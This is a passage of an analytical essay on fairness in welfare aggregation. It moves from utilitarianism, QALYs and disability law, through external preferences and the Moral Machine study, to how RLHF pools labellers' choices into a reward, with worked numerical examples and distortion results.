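Ana starts with a disadvantage, and maximising total utility leaves her with £15,000 less than an equal share because Ben gets more utility from the money. The sum gives a unit of her utility the same weight as a unit of his. A prioritarian who added up the square roots of their utilities would still give Ana only about £19,300, and maximin would give her £40,000.

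Sen argued that utilitarians equalise marginal utility (the gain from the next pound) and ignore total utility (how well off each person is overall). If everyone turned income into utility in the same way, equalising marginal utility would also equalise total utility, which Sen called "egalitarianism by serendipity". Harsanyi had claimed that only utilitarians avoid unfair discrimination between people's equally urgent needs. Sen replied that how badly off someone is can also affect how urgent her need is.

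Sen did not claim that disabled people generally gain less from extra money. If Ana first had to spend £10,000 on equipment and then got as much from the rest of her income as Ben does from his, total welfare would be highest if she received £30,000 and Ben £20,000. Sen's complaint is that utilitarians have no reason to help Ana if she gains less from extra money than Ben does. He did not think that disadvantage must always outweigh total welfare, but anyone who gives it even a little weight of its own is no longer simply maximising the total.

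### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists face Sen's problem when they compare treatments. They calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying years of life by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health, but only 5 for someone with a quality weight of 0.5.

Suppose Ana and Ben will each die without an operation that adds ten years of life. Ben would spend those years in full health, while Ana uses a wheelchair, so hers are given a quality weight of 0.5. An insurer that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would pay up to $1 million for Ben's operation but only $500,000 for Ana's. Unlike willingness to pay, this limit does not depend on either patient's income. The difference comes entirely from Ana's disability, which the operation neither causes nor treats.

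The cost of care can make this worse. If Ana's care costs $60,000 a year and the insurer values each extra year of her life at $50,000, even a free drug that kept her alive would fail the test. Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, study life extension in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. Three of the five authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, a drug company with a stake in how insurers value such treatment.

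QALYs can also favour disabled people. A treatment that raised Ana's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years would add 3 QALYs, while Ben's is already at the maximum of 1. Disabled people are at a disadvantage when a treatment extends life without improving its quality.

The weight of 0.5 may be wrong. According to *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, most QALYs rely on surveys of the general population, and there is no evidence that nondisabled people can accurately report what disabled people experience. If Ana would rate her own life at 0.9, the survey understates her ten years by 4 QALYs, much as health spending understated Black patients' need. Asking disabled people would correct that error, but the higher Ana rates her life, the weaker the case for curing her disability becomes. Over ten years, a cure is worth 5 QALYs if her weight is 0.5, but only 1 if it is 0.9.

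The National Council on Disability (NCD), a federal advisory agency, found enough evidence of discriminatory effects to warrant concern. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of drugs in the United States, replied that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves or harms their quality of life. It also accused NCD of presuming that whatever price a monopoly drugmaker sets is fair. ICER's point about price is reasonable, because an insurer that overpays for one drug has less to spend on other patients, including disabled ones. But it supports using some measure of benefit, not necessarily the one NCD criticised.

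A newer defence from health economists, *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, compares the QALYs that disabled and nondisabled patients gain in five scenarios and then looks at a registry of published analyses. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, announced in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) that the study found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. This is believable for treatments in general, since gains in quality of life can offset smaller gains from longer life, but it would not help Ana, who needs one particular operation.

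### Oregon's plan and the American limits

In the early 1990s Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more of the working poor and pay for it by dropping less effective treatments. Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reports that a state commission ranked 688 treatments, and that Medicaid would cover as many as the legislature voted to fund. Critics said poor children and disabled people would lose necessary care.

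The federal health department refused Oregon permission in August 1992. It found considerable evidence that Oregon had based the list largely on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, a premise inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act. It approved a revised plan in March 1993. NCD (2022) describes the original as a plan to ration care by QALYs and reports that Oregon had recently confirmed it was still using QALYs. ICER says NCD's main report on QALYs gets parts of the measure's history wrong.

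Several federal rules now limit these measures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the health secretary to use QALYs or similar measures as a threshold for Medicare coverage or payment (quoted in a comment letter from AAFA, 2023, an asthma and allergy charity). Researchers can still calculate QALYs under this clause. Another clause forbids Medicare, when it negotiates drug prices, to use certain research in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's (quoted by AAKP, a kidney patients' association).

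A 2024 regulation, *Value assessment methods* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies beyond Medicare to any organisation that receives money from the health department. It forbids these organisations to give disabled people unequal access to care by using a measure that places a lower value on extending life because of disability. Disability Scoop's *States Decline To Drop Lawsuit Threatening Disability Rights Protections* (2026) reported that states suing over disability protections declined to drop their case in January 2026. A month earlier, the department had proposed a narrower change in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2025), to a separate provision about gender identity.

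The US House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a wider ban covering all federal health programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act*, but the bill did not become law. A successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, was still in committee in mid-2026.

The latest dispute concerns foreign prices. From January 2027, in areas with a quarter of its beneficiaries, Medicare will require makers of certain drugs to pay rebates calculated from prices in 19 countries (Grossi, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). PIPC (2026), an advocacy group, argues that this appears to violate the limits on QALYs. USC Schaeffer Center's *GLOBE Model Comment Letter* (2026) objects that many foreign countries use QALYs to decide what a drug is worth. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected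 OECD countries* (2026) lists Canada and Japan, but not Germany, among the countries that use them. All three are among the 19. QALYs affect the rebates only indirectly, because a foreign price also depends on bargaining and on what the country can afford. The drug industry's lawsuit mainly challenges Medicare's legal authority to impose the scheme (Grossi, 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*).

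### Giving every added year the same value

An alternative measure, the equal value of life-years gained, gives each added year of life the same value whatever the patient's quality of life, so Ana's ten years count for as much as Ben's. PIPC notes that this measure undervalues treatments that improve the quality of those extra years.

Suppose two drugs would each add ten years to Ana's life, the first leaving her in constant pain at a quality of 0.3 and the second keeping her at 0.5. The first drug gains 3 QALYs and the second gains 5, but the two score the same if every added year counts equally. An insurer could use QALYs to choose between drugs for the same patient and equal years to choose between patients, but combining the rules this way produces an inconsistency. If Ben would also gain ten years, saving him is exactly as good as saving Ana with either drug, yet the second drug is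 better than the first. The insurer has to give up either transitivity or the idea that the two rules form a single ranking.

### Life-years and lives

A measure that ignores quality of life counts only life-years, and groups differ in life expectancy. Suppose all 100 patients in the hospital are 50 years old and will die soon without treatment. With treatment, members of group A will live another 30 years on average and members of group B another 27. Giving all 50 courses to A saves 1,500 life-years, while giving 40 to A and 10 to B saves 1,470, so maximising life-years again excludes B. If B's lives are shorter because of bad housing or poor medical care, that earlier disadvantage becomes a reason to withhold treatment.

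Counting lives instead gives 50 for either division. But saving someone who will die within a month then counts as much as saving someone with fifty years ahead of her, which few people would accept. Counting life-years gives a natural reason to save the younger patient, but the same reasoning favours women over men of the same age, because women live longer on average. People who accept priority for the young may well reject priority for women.

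Treating age differently from sex can be defended. Everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, so a rule that favours the young can treat people alike over their whole lives, while a rule that favours women never evens out in this way. The clause on drug-price negotiation is stricter about age. Even if each added year counts the same for everybody, saving a 30-year-old is still worth more in total than saving an 80-year-old, which the clause appears to forbid.

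A ministry might respond by giving extra weight to groups with worse lifetime health, but it would then need to measure the gap between groups. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) uses English data to study how the method affects the size of that gap. Suppose richer people live to 80 with 10 years of limiting illness, and poorer people live to 75 with 20. If a year of illness counts as zero, the totals are 70 and 55, a gap of 15 years. If it counts as 0.8, the totals are 78 and 71, a gap of 7. A ministry that set its weights in proportion to the gap would more than halve the extra priority for poorer people by switching from the first method to the second.

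### Which differences equal status rules out

Equal moral status rules out the spending error in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, because that error gave different weight to patients with similar needs. It also gives a strong reason not to use a group average when there is better information about the individual. If a patient in group B has records suggesting she will live another 35 years, she should not lose her place because the group's average is 27.

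Equal status doesn't require ignoring how much a treatment helps, just as it didn't require the clinic to give Ana five hours of physiotherapy for a sprained wrist. The disagreement is about real differences in what people will have after a treatment has worked equally well for them, such as Ana's disability or group B's shorter lives. A utilitarian can point out that quality of life matters to Ana, since she might well want the surgeon to restore her ability to walk if the surgeon could also do that. That is a reason to choose the better outcome for Ana, but it doesn't show that Ben has a stronger claim to be rescued, because each of them would lose all the life they could otherwise have. This argument supports something close to the 2024 regulation, which allows quality of life to guide the choice between treatments but not to reduce a disabled person's access to life-saving care.

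The argument is less convincing when the difference is extreme. Most people would rather save a patient who will recover than one who will never regain consciousness, and the idea that both lose equally because each loses everything they have left doesn't explain this preference. The cause of a difference also matters. A health service that neglected group B for decades can hardly use B's shorter lives to justify treating its members last, though this objection doesn't apply to differences that nobody caused.

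Broome's account of fairness is a way to count these differences without letting small ones decide everything. A lottery among the 100 patients would save 1,470 life-years on average, 30 fewer than giving A every course. The lottery is still better if being shut out is as bad for each of B's 20 patients as losing a year and a half of life. This threshold is far higher than when the gains were 1.01 and 1.00, but it is only about a twentieth of what treatment would give each B patient.

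## When people's preferences about other people are counted

Even if an analyst weights everyone equally, uses a common scale and measures welfare accurately, maximising the total can still disadvantage a group that other people dislike. This happens when the total includes external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get.

### Prejudice in an equal sum

Suppose a town can give a teaching post to Ben, a member of group B, or leave it empty. The post is worth 5 units of welfare to him. Eighty members of group A do not want anyone from B in the job, and each would lose 0.1 units if he got it. Their losses add up to 8 units, so a town that maximises total welfare leaves the post empty. This happens even though the total counts everyone's welfare equally, regardless of who they are.

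The result depends on A's size as well as its hostility. If the 20 members of B objected just as strongly to a candidate from A, they would lose 2 units in total, and the candidate would still get the post. If A had a million members, a loss of 0.00001 each would be enough to keep Ben out.

When claims are equal, even a very slight prejudice can also change which allocation has the highest total. Suppose each of the hospital's 50 courses of treatment produces a gain of one unit, and one member of the public loses 0.001 units whenever a patient from B is treated. Giving 40 courses to A and 10 to B then totals 49.99 units, while giving all 50 to A totals 50.

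Whether the 80 people lose anything depends on what "utility" means. If seeing Ben at work would upset them, they lose utility on most definitions. If they would rather he didn't have the job but would never think about it again, they lose utility only if it means getting what one wants. A utilitarian who counts only happiness can therefore ignore some prejudice, but not the distress of people who hate to see Ben do well.

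She can reply that the example leaves out other effects. If each of the other 19 members of B would lose 0.2 units from seeing him turned away, the total favours hiring him by 8.8 to 8. Such losses may well be realistic, but with 100 hostile people instead of 80, the total would again favour turning him away.

### Dworkin's argument and Hart's reply

Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that utilitarians fail to treat people as equals when they count external preferences, which are preferences about what other people do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his conclusion as saying that equal consideration requires respect for people's personal preferences, which concern what they themselves do or get, but not for their external ones. Utilitarians claim to give everyone's wants the same weight, but when external preferences count, a candidate's chance of getting a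 job depends partly on how much other people respect him, and their contempt becomes a reason to give him less.

Dworkin also described this as double counting, and he applied the point to kindness as well as contempt. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 who do neither want the pool because they admire athletes. If each preference counts as 1, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers' interest once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'.

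The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), an essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. The admirers are people too, each of them has had one vote, and leaving them out would count them as zero. Hart thought that a person who loses such a vote has not been told that he is inferior, only that too few people share his view.

Hart also objected that Dworkin makes liberty depend on what other people feel. Suppose a minority religion wants to hold a procession worth 5 units to its members, and 80 drivers would each lose 0.1 units to the delay. The drivers have nothing against the religion, so their preferences are personal and still count, and the total favours a ban by 8 units to 5. Dworkin's argument does not protect the worshippers here, although they lose the same freedom as they would if the drivers hated them. Hart thought the wrong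 in such cases is the loss of liberty itself.

Hart is right that no one's preference is counted twice in the pool's total, but Dworkin's argument does not depend on double counting. Ben can accept that he was outvoted fairly and still object that his neighbours' opinion of him should not affect whether he gets a job.

### What Harsanyi left out

Harsanyi was a leading defender of adding up utilities, but in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* he excluded "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He reasoned that utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Someone who harbours malice still belongs to the moral community, he wrote, but "not with his whole personality". On this view, the town would give the 80 members of A full weight when deciding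 about their own jobs, but would ignore their objection to Ben.

Harsanyi later went further in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* and excluded all external preferences from the social sum. This avoids having to decide which ones are malicious. But it also removes the pool's 20 admirers from the count, so the theatre wins by 50 to 40, and a minority loses the support of people who wish it well.

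Both exclusions change what Harsanyi's theorem can show. Suppose Ana and Ben envy each other so much that each would rather they both had 9 units of income than both had 10. Once the analyst removes the envy, both prefer 10. The theorem's Pareto premise must then apply to these filtered preferences instead of their actual ones. That seems sensible, but a planner who follows it can no longer say that she is doing what everyone wants.

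### Manski's case for counting social preferences

Manski takes the opposite view. He argues that when economists assume people care only about their own circumstances, as they usually do, they substitute their own values for the public's. Many people care how income is distributed, or whether the tax system treats similar people alike. Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality, or discrimination against particular groups, and holds that a utilitarian sum can include any mixture of sympathy and hostility.

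Manski cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says most economists leave such feelings out so that the allocation does not depend on who is liked or disliked. Manski treats leaving them out mainly as a way to simplify the analysis, but Fleurbaey's reason is also a moral one, and much the same as Dworkin's.

Manski's argument is more persuasive about preferences for equality. In 2021 a medical task force in the United States recommended that doctors stop using race to predict kidney disease. Manski notes that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up in their own predictions to reduce racial disparities. If economists ignored every preference about other people, they would have no reason to find out. They would also have to disregard the British survey that estimated how much extra weight the public gives to badly off people, because it measured preferences about other people's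 welfare.

A planner can take these views seriously without adding them to the total. A resident who thinks the town should help the poor first is giving an opinion about which rule to use, and the town can consider that opinion without treating her as better off whenever it agrees with her. Manski suggests asking people how they want their preferences combined. He admits that a planner would then need a further rule to combine the answers, so the public's preferences cannot settle everything.

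His approach also leaves Ben's position insecure. If 40 other residents would each lose 0.1 units from seeing Ben refused, he gets the post by 9 units to 8. If 20 of them move away, he loses it by 8 to 7, although his own claim has not changed.

### Preferences that deprivation has shaped

A group's low status can also affect the total through its members' preferences about their own lives. People with adaptive preferences want less because they expect to get less. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

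Suppose two villages are the same size. Village A has a clinic, and each resident values a second one at 3 units. Village B has never had a clinic. Each resident there expects one to be worth 2 units, but would value it at 10 after using it for a year. A ministry that follows people's current preferences will build the second clinic in Village A.

Sen gave an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

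Harsanyi's remedy was to count informed preferences, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. He suggested looking at people who have experienced a benefit. If most of them value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if she knew more. This would work for village B, where people don't know what a clinic can do.

Relying on informed preferences works less well when a woman knows what a clinic does but has grown up believing that women should not ask for treatment. Harsanyi accepted that people's informed preferences can differ because of their experiences and social influences, so her preference for treatment might stay weak. Harsanyi thought nobody had good grounds to judge her interests by a standard other than her own preferences, as a planner who overrides her would do. But if the planner accepts her preference,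 the people who taught her to expect little get to decide how much she receives.

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The largest attempt to collect preferences for use in a machine concerned self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game, launched in June 2016, to collect 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a car could not avoid killing one of two groups of one to five characters, and the player chose which group to spare. The characters varied in features such as age, sex, fitness and social status, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choices.

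Players strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On average, a young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one, or roughly 75% against 25% in a direct choice between them. Preferences about sex and status were weaker. Awad and colleagues also compared 130 countries, which fell into three clusters: a Western one that includes North America and much of Europe; an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia; and a Southern one that is mostly Latin America, plus France and some territories it has influenced.

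| Feature | Whom players tended to spare | Differences between clusters | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The young | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern | Weaker in collectivist cultures |
| Sex | Women | Strong in the Southern cluster | Stronger where women have better health and survival |
| Social status | Higher status | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern | Stronger where incomes are less equal |

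The last column is worrying for anyone who wants to use local preferences. A car that followed those preferences would give poor pedestrians the least protection, relative to rich ones, in the countries where incomes are most unequal. It would also tend to do less to spare women in countries where their lives are already shorter than they might be.

A car designed to follow the worldwide average would, with everything else equal, always spare a child over a pensioner, a woman over a man, and an executive over a homeless person. The players were much less consistent. If 55% of people would spare the woman, a car that follows the majority spares her every time, just as the hospital's software turned a 1% difference into complete exclusion. The average also depends on who played. Among the 130 countries, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so in a simple pool one country could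 count about 4,400 times as much as another. Awad and colleagues warn that their players were self-selected and that policymakers should not treat the answers as final.

The choices may not show what the players wanted cars to do, because the game had no option to treat people equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) surveyed people in Britain and the United States. Among respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% of another group chose to treat both equally when given that option.

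The Moral Machine team replied that the wording made the equal-treatment option attractive because it left out the word "kill". Bigman and Gray had tried a version that mentioned killing, and support for equality fell on several questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% to ignore status. The Moral Machine team also had data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. Most of the strong preferences held up, including the one for the young. But among players whose choices had favoured the rich, the most common slider setting for social status was equal treatment. So the evidence that people want cars to ignore sex and status is fairly strong, while the evidence on age is mixed.

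Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A later amendment to Germany's road traffic act, quoted in Sesing (2021), likewise requires that an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system give no further weight to personal features when it cannot avoid endangering human life.

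Under this rule, a manufacturer must disregard people's preference for sparing an executive, whatever their reasons. The rule treats preferences about age the same way. That is crude, because the usual arguments for giving priority to the young involve no contempt for old people, while there is no similar argument for sparing the rich.

### Whether preferences can be filtered

Anyone who removes some preferences from the total has to decide which ones, and Harsanyi knew his theory had a gap here. He cited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that only legitimate interests deserve respect, but noted that Nelson had no clear test for which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

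The effect of Harsanyi's list depends heavily on who applies it. Members of B may resent A's privileges because those privileges are unjust. If officials from A treat this as antisocial resentment and their own wish to keep B out as respect for tradition, they will exclude the wrong preferences. Excluding every external preference gives officials less room to do this, but it also ignores goodwill and a sense of justice.

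External preferences are also hard to identify. A teacher from A may say only that he wants colleagues who share his customs, which is a preference about his own working day. Dworkin recognised that many personal preferences of this kind depend on prejudice, and he doubted that a political process could separate them out. He therefore proposed individual rights as protection against decisions that prejudice had probably influenced. The difficulty is similar when an AI system learns from human judgements, because a person's choice between two answers does not show why they made it.

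In some cases there is no hostile preference to remove. Suppose buying a house is worth 5 units to Ben, and 80 neighbours from A would each lose 0.1 units because house prices would fall. The neighbours may like Ben and care only about their savings. Their losses are personal and real, so neither of Harsanyi's exclusions removes them. Together they lose 8 units, more than the 5 Ben would gain, so maximising the total again means keeping him out. But prices would fall only because potential buyers are prejudiced. To correct the total, the town would have to estimate what houses would cost if nobody minded living next to members of B.

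It would be easier for the town to forbid officials to refuse Ben because of his group or because of how others react to it. This is close to the German approach, and it works even when nobody can tell what people's motives are. The town could still ask residents what they think of the rule, as Manski would want, but their dislike of Ben would not count against letting him move in.

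## What happens when an objective is learned from pooled human feedback

A hospital or a council can write down its objective, but developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of theirs from people's choices between answers. Nobody has to set a welfare weight, but the method of combining these choices still gives some people more influence than others.

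### From choices to a single reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. A language model produces two answers, x and y, to the same prompt.
2. A paid labeller chooses the better answer. Developers typically keep the choice but not the labeller's identity, so the result is pooled feedback.
3. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, or reward, r.
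4. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance of choosing y over x = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(x))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

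This method is a sensible way to learn the preferences of one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when there are many labellers, it treats them as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Some developers instead have an AI system compare the answers using a written list of principles, but people have to settle the same disagreements when they write the list.

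### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 80% of people prefer y to x by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% prefer x to y by 10. Average utility is higher for x, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. Suppose also that each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with their own utilities in place of the rewards.

| Group | Share of people | Preference | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|---|---|
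| Majority | 80% | y by 1 unit | 73.1% |
| Minority | 20% | x by 10 units | 0.005% |

The pooled choices favour y about 58% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.731 is 0.585 and the minority adds almost nothing. The best-fitting rewards put y ahead by ln(0.585/0.415), or about 0.34. A model trained to maximise the reward will therefore give everyone y, which is worse for total welfare and much worse for the minority.

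The minority loses because each choice between two answers records which one a person picked, not how much it matters to them. People who prefer x by 5 units already choose it 99.3% of the time, so doubling their stake to 10 hardly changes the data. If the minority prefers x by 10 units and the majority prefers the other answer by 1, x has the higher total once the minority exceeds 9% of the population, but it gets most of the pooled choices only when the minority exceeds 32%.

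Noisier choices would help here. If the stakes were 0.1 and 1 instead of 1 and 10, y would win only 47% of the time, so the pooled choices would favour x. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences in utility, so a preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability almost ten times as far from 50%. The curve is flat for large differences, so the choices mostly show which option people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

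Training can then turn a modest lead into a near-certainty. In the idealised version of the fourth step, the chance of an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(s × r), where s is how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. If x and y start out equally likely, the gap of 0.34 gives y a 58% chance when s is 1 and a 97% chance when s is 10. Many developers also ask several labellers about each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, which reduces the minority's influence before the fitting starts. With five labellers drawn at random, y would win about 66% of these verdicts.

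Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a realistic example of the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student may never find out how to afford college.

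### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

In that example, the customer's income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data used to fit the reward. They proved that fitting one reward over hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

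The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting rewards correctly predict each answer's average win rate. If an answer wins 70% of its comparisons on average, the rewards must also predict 70%, because otherwise the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering that answer's reward. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

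With only two answers, the Borda count picks the one that wins more often. A third answer can change the result. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer A to B and B to C, the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
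| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most labellers prefer A to both B and C. Without C, A would come first. The Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves, and here it helps the minority.

B came first because the language model happened to produce C, not because anyone decided that the minority should win. If the model had also produced three slightly reworded copies of A, each version of A would win 54% of its comparisons on average, against 52% for B, and A would lead again. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

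The labellers could also change the result by lying. If the 60 who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Pooling ranks answers by average utility when disagreement is random and equally large for every answer, so it does little harm when labellers vary only in how they judge quality. It ranks answers wrongly when one answer divides people much more than the others, as information about the Pell Grant does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if people pick the answer they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

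A defender of pooling can fairly reply that ignoring very strong preferences is safer, because a system that followed them would cater to fanatics and to Nozick's utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that serving people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But ignoring very strong preferences treats a fanatic and a student who can't afford college in the same way.

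They also tested pooling on real data published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Labellers had chosen the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful answer in others. They fitted rewards to each set separately and to both together, then checked how often each reward favoured a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

| Data used to fit the reward | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
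|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious reward | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers estimated a range of possible rewards for each answer and used a value near the bottom. This penalises answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other, even though the data do not record which standard each labeller used. A developer could use the same method to find answers that divide people, but it would not show which people dislike an answer. The cautious reward can also work against a minority. For example, it might remove information about the Pell Grant, which also divides people.

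The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores of other answers. Real reward models have to generalise to answers that nobody has compared, so raising one answer's score also affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features, the best-fitting model can rank one answer below another even when every labeller prefers the first.

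### How much welfare pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. They divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the trained model's average utility, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the trained model gives people half the average utility that the best model would.

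Their model puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. A number β, the same for everybody, sets how closely choices follow utility, so that a person facing a gap of d chooses the better answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−βd). If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

however many people take part. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, they proved an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

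| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case may be lower than the figure in the last column, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses an example in which a small minority has a lot at stake. Suppose β is 10 and about 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between two answers splits 50–50 in the pooled data. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, five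 times that of the others, but the pooled data give no way to identify it.

The 80/20 example is less extreme. Dividing its utilities by 10 puts them between 0 and 1 and makes β equal to 10. Always giving x yields an average utility of 0.2 and always giving y yields 0.08, so the loss is a factor of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues also showed that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion in the table. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, rather than using a single reward. This protects better against the worst case, but it would not help the minority in the 80/20 example, because when there are only two answers and y wins 58% of the comparisons, the method chooses y every time.

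RLHF's guarantee gets much worse when developers keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do. Suppose labellers compare answers A and B almost entirely with a third answer, C, which the original model hardly ever gives. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, but 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. If β is 10, A and B both lose to C more than 99.9% of the time. B loses slightly less often because its few supporters almost always choose it, so B gets a higher reward than A. The trained model has to stay too close to the original to give C, so it gives B, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high. Here pooling favours a tiny minority, so it does not consistently favour the majority.

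That example is contrived, because the labellers spend nearly all their time on an answer the model almost never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including one of the original three researchers, respond to the pessimistic result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with a closer analysis of RLHF with capped rewards. The paper concentrates on the mismatch between the answers that labellers compare and those the model gives before RLHF, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Developers can reduce the mismatch by having labellers compare the model's own typical answers, but this would not remove the loss in the 80/20 example, where x and y may both be typical.

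Developers can do better if they know which groups a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that matches the best possible guarantee for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. In the 80/20 example, giving each group its preferred answer would give an average gain of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units, compared with 2 for the best single answer. But the developer has to record group membership during training and check it again whenever someone uses the system, and some decisions can't vary by group, such as which treatment programme to offer when a hospital can run only one.

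### The labelling pool sets the weights

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that pooled RLHF has, on average, the same effect on each person's welfare as picking a labeller at random for every query and giving the answer that labeller would choose.

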